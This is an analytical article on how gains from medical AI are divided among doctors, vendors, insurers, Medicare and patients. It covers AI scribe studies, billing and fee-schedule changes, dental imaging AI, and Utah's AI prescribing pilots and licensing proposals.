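Scribes are the best-studied AI tool in medical practice. Studies fairly consistently find that scribes save doctors a modest amount of time on notes, and that doctors use little of that time for extra visits.

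*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest study. It followed 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five American academic health systems and 6,772 who did not. The researchers compared how each group's working time changed over the same months (difference-in-differences), so that a trend affecting everyone would not count as an effect of the scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, a drop of about 10%, and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

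At this rate, a doctor who sees patients two days a week would save about half an hour a week, enough for at least one more 20-minute visit. The average clinician in the study added half a visit a week. Primary care clinicians saved the most time of any specialty group, about 27 minutes, but their visits did not rise significantly. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants added nearly two visits a week. None of the five systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for the scribe.

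Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits gained more, saving 27 minutes and adding one visit a week, but only 32% of those with access used it that much. Some of this difference may come from the clinicians rather than the tool, since those who find the scribe helpful will use it more.

Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, so randomised trials are a useful check. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla or their usual way of working for two months. Nabla cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX had no significant effect. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which probably reduced the measured effects, and they reported occasional clinically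 significant errors.

The Wisconsin trial gave 66 clinicians the Abridge scribe in three randomly ordered waves over 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes and that their score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale. Work outside hours also fell, but that result disappeared when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

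In a Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed the work using a standard method instead of relying on computer logs. Nine clinicians spent 4.5 minutes documenting each consultation with the scribe and 5.3 minutes without it, but the total time per patient hardly changed. The clinicians looked at their patients more when they used the scribe. Patients may value this, but no insurer pays for it.

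Doctors' impressions of AI scribes are more favourable than the measurements. In a study of more than 300 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, 86.5% believed the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but the measured savings were modest and bore little relation to what each doctor perceived, according to the university. User satisfaction in surveys is therefore weak evidence of a financial gain.

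### What they add to revenue

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 doctors at UCSF, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. Relative to the trend among non-adopters, adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs and saw 0.80 more patients a week. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. Over 52 weeks, the extra RVUs come to about 94, worth $3,044 at Medicare's 2025 rate.

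RVUs rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8%, so about half of the gain came from more visits and half from billing more for each visit. The higher billing could reflect extra services, fuller notes of work doctors were already doing, or bills that overstate the work. The study's data cannot separate these explanations. The gain from higher billing may also be less secure. An insurer is unlikely to object to an extra visit, but Cigna, for example, began automatically marking down many higher-level visit claims in October 2025, according to Digital Health Insights.

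At Providence, another American health system, RVUs rose after doctors began using a scribe, while the number of appointments per day stayed the same (Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*). *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and billing codes, describes vendors shifting their sales pitch from freeing doctors' evenings to raising hospitals' revenue. Commure cites an estimate that a rival product is worth $13,049 per clinician a year, more than four times the UCSF figure. The estimate comes from a single health system and attributes the money to coding.

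Rotenstein and colleagues found a smaller effect of $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,008 a year. They counted only fees for standard visits, at Medicare rates, and called the estimate conservative. The two studies are not fully independent, because UCSF was one of the five systems and nearly a third of the clinicians who had scribes were from there.

Whether this covers the subscription depends on the price. The table uses three prices: Commure's $59 a month; a third-party estimate of $2,500 a year for Abridge, which some of the five health systems used; and the $500 a month that Melissa Lucarelli, a family doctor in rural Wisconsin, told Medical Economics she would have to pay for a scribe connected to her record system.

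| Price of the scribe | Cost per year | Left from $3,044 (Holmgren and colleagues) | Left from $2,008 (Rotenstein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $59 a month | $708 | $2,336 | $1,300 |
| $2,500 a year | $2,500 | $544 | –$492 |
| $500 a month | $6,000 | –$2,956 | –$3,992 |

Both estimates have wide margins of error, with plausible ranges of about $1,450 to $4,630 in the UCSF study and $1,040 to $2,980 in the five-system study. Every figure in these ranges covers the $59 scribe but falls short of $6,000. Lucarelli's three-provider practice decided to wait, which on these figures saved it about $9,000 a year.

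The figures in the top row may be too optimistic, because neither study tested a $59 product. Commure offers one-click transfer of notes into the patient record only to larger groups, so small practices copy and paste. If that takes 30 seconds per note, a doctor with 20 patients a day spends ten minutes a day on it, more than half the time the average clinician saved.

### Who keeps the money

The gain to be shared is smaller than the revenue, because extra visits use supplies and staff time, someone has to set up the AI scribe and train people to use it, and the doctor has to check the notes. Medical Economics cites a simulation in which 70% of scribes' notes contained errors, most often omissions, which are hard to spot. Contracts usually make the doctor responsible for any errors.

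Suppose the extra costs come to $300 a year, and the scribe brings in the $3,044 from the UCSF study. An employed doctor paid by RVU usually earns a set rate for each work RVU. Suppose that rate is $50 and half of the 94 extra RVUs are work RVUs. The doctor's pay then rises by about $2,350, and the employer pays for the scribe.

| The doctor is | Doctor's gain, scribe at $708 | Employer's gain | Doctor's gain, scribe at $2,500 | Employer's gain |
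|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner | $2,036 | – | $244 | – |
| An employee paid by RVU | $2,350 | –$314 | $2,350 | –$2,106 |
| An employee on salary | $0 | $2,036 | $0 | $244 |

The employee paid by RVU does best, because they receive most of the revenue and bear none of the cost. The employer's real loss would be smaller than this, or zero, since private insurers usually pay more than Medicare. An employer can also lower the rate per RVU when the contract comes up for renewal. A doctor on salary gets no extra money at first but may get an easier day.

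Hospitals also have reason to pay for scribes because they may help keep doctors from leaving. Medical Economics reports an American Medical Association estimate that replacing a primary care doctor costs between $500,000 and $1 million or more. A hospital that buys 200 scribes at $2,500 a year each spends $500,000 a year, so it breaks even if the scribes persuade one doctor a year to stay. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, told the magazine that the hospital might lose a fair number of doctors if it turned the scribes off. Once most hospitals offer scribes, though, doing so no longer gives any hospital an advantage in hiring, and doctors get the benefit as a normal part of the job.

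The gain is much larger where the software replaces a person. At Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the health system's costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped. The health system kept that money and used part of it to cut a budget. An independent doctor who employs a human scribe could keep a similar saving, but one who types their own notes has no scribe's wage to save.

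### Free scribes and bundled scribes

Competition among stand-alone scribes is intense. Freed offers unlimited notes for $79 a month, Heidi Health has a permanent free tier, and Glass Health advertises unlimited free scribing to verified American clinicians. Doximity, a professional network for doctors that earns most of its money from drug companies and hospitals, also offers a free scribe. Wachter says that the first products were "breathtakingly good" but became commodities within two years. Investors' money may partly explain the low prices. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* reports that investors put nearly $1.6 billion into scribe companies in the first nine months of 2025. Some free tiers may end when that money runs out, but a doctor who pays by the month can easily switch to another product.

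Vendors of record systems have now entered the market. Epic, which has 42% of the American hospital market, released its own scribe in February 2026. athenahealth includes a scribe in its record system at no extra charge, according to HIT Consultant (2026), and athenahealth (2026) announced in August that its new AI features were available to 170,000 clinicians. For a practice already on that system, this is a better deal than any in the table above. The practice keeps the whole $3,044, less any share of collections it pays the vendor. At the invented rate of 5%, that share is $152 per doctor, so a vendor paid this way still earns money from a scribe it doesn't charge for.

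The danger to the practice is that the vendor later raises the price of the bundle. A doctor can cancel a stand-alone scribe that doubles in price, but a practice can cancel a bundled one only by leaving the record system, which is the hold-up problem described earlier. If changing systems would cost a three-doctor practice $60,000, spread over five years, its vendor can charge up to $1,000 a month more than a rival. That is $333 per doctor, several times the price of a good stand-alone scribe. The vendor may never charge that much, particularly if it is trying to win new customers, who can still compare the full price of each system before they commit.

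Bundling can also weaken the companies that keep prices down. If most practices accept the scribe that comes with their records software, fewer will buy one from Freed or Heidi, and some of those companies will close. So far, athenahealth has let each clinician in a practice choose among several companies' scribes under a single contract, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Athenahealth to embed Microsoft Dragon Copilot in EHR*. That preserves competition over quality, though athenahealth still decides which scribes to offer and on what terms.

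Hospitals on Epic have a different problem because they cannot predict what they will pay for its AI. In *‘It could be $10. It could be $10K’* (Bruce, 2026), technology executives, including Amy Trainor of Ochsner Health, explain that the bill depends on how much people use the AI, which model it runs on and how many patients write to the chatbot. This is closer to how hospitals pay for a surgical robot's instruments than to a flat subscription.

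Small practices fare worst when the connected version is expensive. A doctor whose record system has no built-in scribe has to choose between a cheap tool that requires copying notes by hand and a connected one at a price like Lucarelli's. Lucarelli hopes that AI will eventually just be part of the record system. That would solve her immediate problem but make the record system harder to leave.

### Dental software that insurers also buy

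Overjet and Pearl, two American companies, sell dentists AI that reads X-rays, marking likely decay and measuring how much bone supports each tooth. The Food and Drug Administration cleared Overjet's bone measurements in 2021 and Pearl's main product in 2022. A dentist can show the patient a coloured outline around a cavity, which may persuade someone who would otherwise put off a filling. Research on these programs mostly measures how accurately they find disease, which does not show how much they add to a practice's income.

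Overjet also sells to dental insurers, who use its software to review claims. For example, insurers commonly pay for deep cleaning below the gums only if X-rays show bone loss. They once had to pay a dentist to assess the X-rays, which was too expensive to do for every claim, but software can measure the bone loss in all of them.

Suppose a practice pays $300 a month for such a program, and it helps the dentist find three more cases of gum disease a month, each worth $1,000 after supplies. The practice gains $3,000 a month. The patients' insurer then starts using similar software and rejects two claims a month that it used to pay, each also worth $1,000, and the practice cannot collect that money from the patients. The gain falls to $1,000, or $700 after the subscription. A dentist who never bought the program loses $2,000 a month to the same rejections, and would now have good reason to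 buy it.

Some of the rejected claims may have been for treatment that patients did not need, in which case patients gain as well as the insurer. But the supplier earns fees from both dentists and insurers. Insurers used to accept a dentist's reading of an X-ray in most cases because checking it cost too much. Now the reading has to agree with a measurement that the insurer can buy.

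## How insurers and patients claim the gains

An insurer with its own software can reject individual claims. It can also pay less for every claim, as Medicare began doing in 2026 on the assumption that doctors get faster each year. Medicare can take decades to lower the price of a service that has become quicker to provide, while private insurers can do so at the next contract renewal.

### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

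Medicare's work RVUs depend partly on how long a service takes, and most of the time estimates come from surveys of doctors. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, does not revalue every service every year, so a procedure can get quicker for a long time while its fee stays the same. CMS believes that many of its time figures are "overinflated", according to HealthLeaders. In its proposal for the 2026 rules, CMS (2025) said it might prefer studies that measure time to surveys that few doctors answer.

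The efficiency adjustment is a shortcut that avoids measuring each service:

1. Medicare's actuaries estimate each year how fast productivity is growing in American business as a whole, outside farming. They use a ten-year average, which smooths out booms and recessions.
2. CMS added up the last five of these figures. ACC's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer*, from the American College of Cardiology, lists them as 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%, which makes 2.5%.
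3. From January 2026, CMS cut work RVUs by 2.5% for 91% of services, along with the minutes it has on file for the procedure itself.
4. It plans to make a further adjustment every three years.

The exemptions cover services that CMS classes as time-based, such as office visits and care management, as well as maternity care, new services and anything on Medicare's telehealth list. Office visits are only partly time-based, because doctors can bill them either by time or by how complicated the problem is. A doctor who bills by complexity earns the same for a quicker visit as for a longer one.

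The invented service from earlier, with 4 RVUs in total, shows why the fee falls by less than 2.5%.

| | Before the adjustment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work RVUs | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Practice expense RVUs | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Malpractice RVUs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| Fee at $33.40 per RVU | $133.60 | $131.93 |

Work makes up half of this fee, so a 2.5% cut in work RVUs lowers the whole fee by 1.25%. The AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025) puts the average effect on most specialties at about 1%.

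Medicare pays most of this money back out, because CMS has to offset changes in RVUs to keep total spending roughly the same. For 2026 it raised the dollar rate by 0.49% to make up for the adjustment and some smaller changes. With neither the increase nor the cut, the service in the table would have paid $132.95, so its net loss is about $1.02. An exempt service of 4 RVUs gains 65 cents. The adjustment therefore moves income from surgeons and other specialists to family doctors and psychiatrists, and patients gain little.

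The cut is also small compared with the gain from a good tool. A doctor whose new tool halves the time for this service can do two in the old slot and collect $263.86 instead of $133.60. The adjustment reduces that increase by only $3.34. A doctor whose work takes as long as before loses $1.67 per service, with no time saved to offset it.

### The doctors' objections

Most of the objections concern the blanket cut. The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology (ASNC, 2026) points out that the productivity figure measures the whole economy, not doctors' work. Radiology managers call the adjustment "arbitrary and not resource-based", according to AuntMinnie's *Does CMS 2026 proposed rule enforce efficiency at a cost to practices?*. The ACC adds that CMS had already lowered the RVUs of some of these services in the past five years because they had become quicker, so it is cutting those doctors'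 pay twice for the same saving.

The cardiologists also object that hospitals get better terms. Medicare raises hospital rates for inflation each year and then subtracts productivity growth. In the 2026 proposal, this meant 3.2% less 0.8%, an increase of 2.4%. Doctors now get the subtraction without the inflation increase. Most receive a permanent update of 0.25% a year, while CMS expected practice costs to grow by 2.7% in 2026. Three years at those rates would reduce what a fee can buy by about 7%, far more than the efficiency adjustment does. Inflation therefore reduces doctors' gains more than any deliberate cut, and it also lowers the real fees of doctors who have gained nothing.

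The ACC also warns that endless cuts would bring the value of most services close to zero. That is true in principle, but at the recent average of 0.5% a year, work RVUs would take about 140 years to halve.

Employed doctors may lose more from the adjustment than owners do, because many contracts set pay by the RVU. Suppose a hospital pays a surgeon $50 for each work RVU and the surgeon does 6,000 a year. If the adjustment cuts the count for the same operations to 5,850, the surgeon's pay falls by $7,500. If every patient were on Medicare, the hospital would lose only about $5,000 in fees for that work, so it would gain about $2,500 a year until the surgeon negotiated a higher rate.

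### What the 2027 rule changed

Medicare's dollar rate falls by 2.31% in 2027, but none of the fall comes from a new efficiency adjustment. The figures in Littrell (2026), in *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*, account for all of it:

| | Rate per RVU for most doctors |
|---|---|
| 2026 rate | $33.40 |
| After a one-year 2.5% increase from Congress expires | $32.59 |
| After the permanent 0.25% update | $32.67 |
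| After a 0.12% cut to offset changes in RVUs | $32.63 |

Congress could still replace the expired money, and KFF expected it to discuss this before the end of the year. Under the three-year plan, the next efficiency adjustment comes in 2029.

The 2027 rule contains one narrower cut that works on the same principle. When a doctor sees a patient and performs a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 80% of the usual fee for the cheaper of the two. CMS argues that the procedure's fee already covers some of the work of the visit. If the procedure pays $150 and the visit $100, the doctor will collect $230 instead of $250. CMS first proposed to pay 50% and to include major operations, but retreated after doctors objected. It expects dermatologists, podiatrists and ear, nose and throat doctors to lose the most.

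CMS wants to stop relying on the AMA's surveys of practice costs and use regularly updated, auditable figures instead. This change is slower but may matter more to practices that buy equipment. If CMS succeeds, fees will fall sooner after a machine or program gets cheaper, and practices will have less time to profit from the lower price.

### Four decades of cataract surgery

Cataract surgery shows how the gains are divided over time. A surgeon removes the eye's clouded lens and puts in an artificial one. In the early 1980s this often took nearly an hour, required a large incision and could mean a night or more in hospital. Surgeons now break up the lens with an ultrasound probe, remove it through an opening a few millimetres wide and insert a folded replacement. This typically takes 10 to 20 minutes, and the patient goes home the same day.

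In the mid-1980s, Medicare based the surgeon's fee for cataract surgery on what doctors in the area usually charged, commonly well over $1,000. Congress singled out the operation for cuts later that decade, and by 2025 the fee was a little over $500. Consumer prices roughly tripled in that time, so the fee fell by more than four fifths in real terms. Even a surgeon who does three operations an hour now bills Medicare less per hour, after inflation, than one who did a single operation an hour in 1985.

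The fee lagged behind the fall in operating time. The work value of a standard cataract operation stayed a little above 10 for two decades after the RVU system began in 1992, even as surgeons kept getting faster. Medicare's published fee schedules then show two large cuts, both after new surveys of surgeons.

| | Operating minutes on file | Work RVUs | Payment for the surgeon's work |
|---|---|---|---|
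| 2012 | about 30 | 10.52 | $358 |
| 2013 | 21 | 8.52 | $290 |
| 2020 | 20 | 7.35 | $265 |
| 2026 | about 20 | 7.17 | $239 |

The last column multiplies the work RVUs by that year's dollar rate and leaves out practice expenses and malpractice insurance. The 2020 cut came mostly from surgeons reporting fewer follow-up visits, which are covered by the fee for the operation. CMS says several years of data show that many of the follow-up visits covered by surgical fees do not happen, so these fees may fall further.

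Cataract surgeons found other sources of income. Medicare pays the hospital or surgery centre separately, and this payment is more than twice the surgeon's fee. Many surgeons own shares in a surgery centre, so they receive part of this payment. Since 2005, patients have also been able to pay extra for lenses that let them see both near and far without glasses, and surgeons set that price. Surgeons with either source of income could make up for much of what they lost on the basic fee.

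The 2026 rules again made the surgeon's own fee less attractive. CMS halved part of the allowance for office costs when a doctor works in a hospital or surgery centre, because it believes that most such doctors no longer run a separate office. Payments for doctors' work there fell by 7% overall, while payments for work in doctors' offices rose by 4%. The AMA replies that independent surgeons still pay staff to book and bill their operations, and its survey found indirect costs of $62 per hour of patient care for hospital-based surgery. Independent cataract surgeons lose money under a rule that CMS designed with employed doctors in mind, which gives them another reason to sell their practices.

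### The billing contest over AI scribes

Private insurers can respond to a new tool much faster than Medicare. American doctors bill office visits at levels from 1 to 5, and a higher level pays more but requires notes that show a more complicated problem. Busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how hard a decision was, so a scribe that records everything can support a higher level. *Policy brief* reports that work RVUs rose 11% at Riverside Health in Virginia, according to its scribe vendor, and that recorded diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 at a Texas cancer group. As in the earlier studies of scribes, some of these increases may reflect inflated billing.

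In 2025 Cigna introduced automatic markdowns that lower many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the notes clearly justify them. Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans, has introduced similar reviews. Insurers can also audit more claims, or offer lower rates when contracts renew, which affects every doctor in the network.

In an invented example, two practices each bill an insurer for 1,000 visits a year, half at level 3 for $90 and half at level 4 for $130. One buys a scribe for $708 a year and moves 100 visits from level 3 to level 4. The insurer then lowers all its rates until its total spending returns to its original level.

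| | Practice with a scribe, after paying for it | Practice without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before either has a scribe | – | $110,000 |
| One buys a scribe | $113,292 | $110,000 |
| The insurer cuts its rates by 1.8% | $111,256 | $108,036 |
| Both have scribes, and the rates are 3.5% below the original | $109,292 | – |

In the last row, both practices are worse off by exactly the price of the scribe, and only the vendor has gained. This is the agricultural treadmill with an insurer in place of the market. The practice that waited also spent some time on the lower rates before its billing rose, and the policy brief warns that late adopters could lose in this way. It expects small practices and clinics for poor patients to be among them, because large hospital groups have the staff to set up the tools and check the billing. The sums above leave out any time the scribe saves, which an insurer cannot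 take back.

Fuller notes have a different effect in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays a fixed amount per member. That amount is higher for members with more recorded illnesses, so extra diagnoses raise the plan's revenue. The doctor gets a share only if the contract provides for one. An insurer that sells both Medicare Advantage and ordinary private insurance therefore has reason to welcome thorough notes for its Medicare patients and challenge them for the others. Medicare already reduces its payments to these plans to allow for the extra diagnoses they record, and it can reduce them further as scribes spread. Until it does, taxpayers pay for the increase. In ordinary private insurance, employers and workers pay for it through their premiums.

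The policy brief recommends that practices ask vendors for a contract clause refunding some of their money if insurers offset the increase in billing. A two-doctor practice is unlikely to get such a clause, but it can pay by the month and cancel if the gain disappears.

### When Medicare pays for the AI itself

Medicare has no separate payment for AI scribes, so practices have to cover the cost out of their ordinary fees. An AMA panel is advising on how to pay for AI, including whether a scribe should count as a practice expense. If CMS added the cost to the RVUs for office visits, every doctor would receive the money, including those without a scribe. Vendors could then charge more, knowing that their customers had been given money for scribes.

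A few AI tools have their own billing codes. Since 2021, practices have been able to bill for software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Medicare pays roughly $40 per exam. If the vendor charged $25, the practice would have $15 for the camera and staff time. Hospitals receive about $1,000 for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, and they pay HeartFlow for each analysis. The price of such a tool then depends more on what Medicare pays than on what the software costs to run. A vendor with no close rival can raise its charge until the practice is barely willing to use the tool.

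Remote patient monitoring is the clearest example of money passing through the practice. Patients take readings such as blood pressure at home on a connected device, and a nurse reviews them each month. Medicare pays the practice, but many practices hire an outside company to supply the devices and the nurses. For 2027, CMS proposed to pay only when the practice's own employees do the work. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*, reports that the virtual care industry protested and CMS put off the rule until January 2029. Industry lobbyists want to use the two years to find other ways to prevent fraud.

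The rule would move income from vendors to practices, but only to practices with enough patients. Suppose Medicare pays $100 a month per patient, and an outside company charges $70 of that to do all the work. A practice could instead pay $25 per patient for devices and $8,000 a month for a nurse.

| Patients monitored | Practice keeps with an outside company | Practice keeps with its own nurse |
|---|---|---|
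| 60 | $1,800 | –$3,500 |
| 200 | $6,000 | $7,000 |

The larger practice would be slightly better off employing a nurse. The smaller one would probably stop offering the service, unless it could hire someone for a few hours a week. The vendor, which now collects $4,200 a month from the smaller practice, would collect at most the price of the devices.

CMS is also claiming some of the gain directly. It proposed to lower what it pays for remote monitoring because the devices may now cost less than it first estimated, and the final rule revised the values. Practices and vendors that had been profiting from cheaper devices will keep less of the gain from 2027. Medicare noticed this fall in prices within a few years, but it took two decades to act on shorter cataract operations.

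### Prices that practices set themselves

Most dentists can stop accepting an insurer's prices, which few doctors can afford to do. The American Dental Association surveyed 686 dentists in the third quarter of 2025, and Becker's Dental's *25% of dentists have dropped insurers in 2025* (2025) reports that 25.7% had already left at least one insurance network that year. Another 24.2% said they might do so before the year ended, and half had no such plans. The answers are self-reported, and a dentist who left one small network counts the same as one who left them all. Even so, the share who had left a network is far above the 1% of doctors who have opted out of Medicare.

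A dentist gains by leaving an insurer's network if the higher price makes up for the patients who go elsewhere. If the insurer pays $800 for a crown that the dentist would otherwise sell for $1,200, and supplies and laboratory work cost $200, the dentist keeps $600 per crown in the network and $1,000 outside it. Leaving is then more profitable if fewer than 40% of these patients go. A dentist with a waiting list can lose more, since other patients will fill the appointments. Patients who stay pay $400 more per crown if their plan contributes as much as before, and more than that if it contributes less outside the network.

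A dentist outside the network also keeps the gain from a new tool for longer. If a milling machine cuts the cost of a crown by $100, no insurer can take that $100 back in the next contract. But the dentist still has to compete for patients who now see the whole price, and every other dentist in town can buy the same machine. Laser eye surgeons also had no insurers to deal with, and their prices fell by $400 in a few years.

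## Whether a professional licence stays scarce when AI can treat patients

A dentist who leaves an insurer's network can raise prices partly because only someone with a licence may fit a crown. The whole case for practitioners keeping the gains from automation depends on this restriction, which AI companies are now testing. In Utah, software renews prescriptions and treats acne under a doctor's licence, and doctors may eventually check only a sample of its decisions. A licence would still be compulsory, but each company would need very few licence holders.

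### What a licence secures

State law allows only licensed professionals to diagnose and treat disease and prescribe drugs. Medicare and private insurers also generally pay only for care that a licensed clinician provides or supervises. In return, licence holders have to answer for their errors, because patients can sue them for malpractice and the state can revoke their licences.

AI that only advises a doctor does not break these rules, but AI that decides by itself does, unless a state sets them aside. In 2024 Utah created an office that can set them aside for one company at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers a company whose software renews prescriptions. The state's licensing division promises not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not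 to discipline the doctor named on the prescription for unprofessional conduct if lending their name is all they do. Patients can still sue. Doctors who lend their names this way earn money from their licences without using their judgement.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for up to 90 days at a time. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects and other medicines. The software approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. According to Gizmodo, Doctronic planned to charge $4 per renewal at first and later switch to insurance payments or an annual fee.

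Under the agreement, doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review renewals for the next 1,000 after they are issued, and then check 5% to 10% each month. The state has since lengthened the first stage by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a clinician was still authorising every request in November 2026, more than a year after the parties signed.

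Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The 91% rate would still be too low in Legion Health's similar pilot for psychiatric drugs. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, that pilot must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 renewals before oversight loosens.

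In October 2026, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, go further and issue new prescriptions. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, subscriptions start at $4.99 a month and oversight loosens in three stages:

- A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
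- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each prescription after the app has issued it.
- After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

According to the state's own description, which is stricter in places, two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, doctors and software must agree at least 95% of the time before that stage ends, and at least 10% of cases must be audited each month in the final stage. Every prescription still carries the name of a licensed doctor.

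### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy by itself. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness. An assistant in a family doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. In the trial that led to its authorisation, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

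The practice that takes the photographs bills for the exam and pays the vendor. The eye specialist or optometrist who would have examined the patient earns nothing from the screening, though the software sends them patients who need treatment. Whether they lose overall depends on how busy they are. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, and his colleagues ran a trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh. Specialists there completed 1.59 patient visits an hour when the AI screened people first, compared with 1.14 without it. A specialist with a long waiting list could earn more by seeing more patients, but one with empty appointments would have fewer patients.

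### The FDA's line between advice and a device

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, which can mean expensive testing before a company may sell it. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinicians can check the basis of its advice themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on the subject in January 2026. Akula (2026), in *Beyond AI Scribes*, notes that most AI scribes clearly fall outside device regulation, but that vendors are adding features that spot gaps in care and prepare orders for the doctor to sign.

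A program that suggests a cholesterol drug can qualify as advice rather than a medical device if it shows the test results and guideline behind the suggestion, but probably not if it gives no reasons. Software that interprets medical images or directs patients is generally a device. Including a doctor who can check the reasoning may therefore save the vendor the cost of FDA review. This gives doctors some bargaining power, but the law requires only that they be able to check the advice, so a vendor can comply with a doctor who approves nearly everything.

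The FDA has not used this power against Doctronic. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the agency declined to comment on the Utah programme, saying the issue was outside its remit. For now, state licensing law does more than federal device law to keep a doctor involved in prescribing.

### Owner, supervisor or neither

AI could leave clinicians as owners who use it, as paid supervisors of a company's AI, or with no part in routine care.

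| Arrangement | Who collects the patient's payment | What the clinician earns |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician owns the practice and uses AI | The practice | The gain, less the supplier's fees and any fall in price |
| Clinician supervises a company's AI | The company | A wage or a fee for each review |
| Company treats patients without a clinician | The company | Nothing |

A practice owner can use AI to get more from the rest of the staff. A Utah pilot is testing whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Suppose a dentist spends ten minutes examining each of 12 hygiene patients a day, and the tool makes half of those examinations unnecessary. The dentist gains an hour for better-paid work, and the practice still collects the check-up fees. But if the law later let hygienists run their own practices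 with the tool, they would compete with the dentist for those patients.

A supervising doctor's value to the company depends on how many patients they can cover. In a hypothetical version of Nolla's business, each patient pays $4.99 a month and needs one prescribing decision a month. A doctor takes five minutes to review a decision, and one patient in 20 also needs a ten-minute call. Each month, a full-time doctor works 150 hours and costs the company $25,000.

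| Oversight | Doctor's time per patient per month | Patients per doctor | Monthly revenue per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors approve every decision | 10.5 minutes | 857 | $4,300 |
| One doctor reviews every decision afterwards | 5.5 minutes | 1,636 | $8,200 |
| One doctor reviews a tenth of decisions | 1 minute | 9,000 | $44,900 |

The company loses money on every doctor it hires until doctors no longer have to review every decision. It breaks even when a doctor spends about 1.8 minutes a month on each patient. But the strict stages apply only to the first 500 patients. If each patient needed one decision, reviewing all 500 would take 50 hours of doctors' time and cost about $8,300, a small amount to pay for access to the lighter rules.

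Once the company checks only a sample, the doctor receives $25,000 of the $44,900 in revenue, leaving the company $19,900 for software, marketing and profit. If the company later doubled its price and kept its patients, revenue would rise by $44,900, but it would have no reason to pay the doctor more, because the doctor has no patients or premises of their own and any doctor with a Utah licence could do the job.

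Patients would probably get the largest share, since $4.99 is far less than the price of an ordinary visit. If those 9,000 people would otherwise have seen a doctor twice a year, their 1,500 visits a month would have occupied nearly four doctors, each seeing 400 patients a month. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, expects instead to reach people who would have gone without care (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). If he is right, dermatologists will lose less work than this estimate suggests.

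Doctronic already acts as an intermediary between doctors and patients in another way. Its chatbot is free, and users who want a doctor can pay $39 for a video visit with one from its network, which has more than 100 doctors in Utah. The patient chooses Doctronic, so the doctor depends on the company for patients.

### Licensing the company

In September 2026 the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, published a model state law that would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes its terms. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional two-year licence. Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of a board appointed by the governor.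 Each company would name a doctor as medical director, who would not automatically be liable for the AI's errors. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

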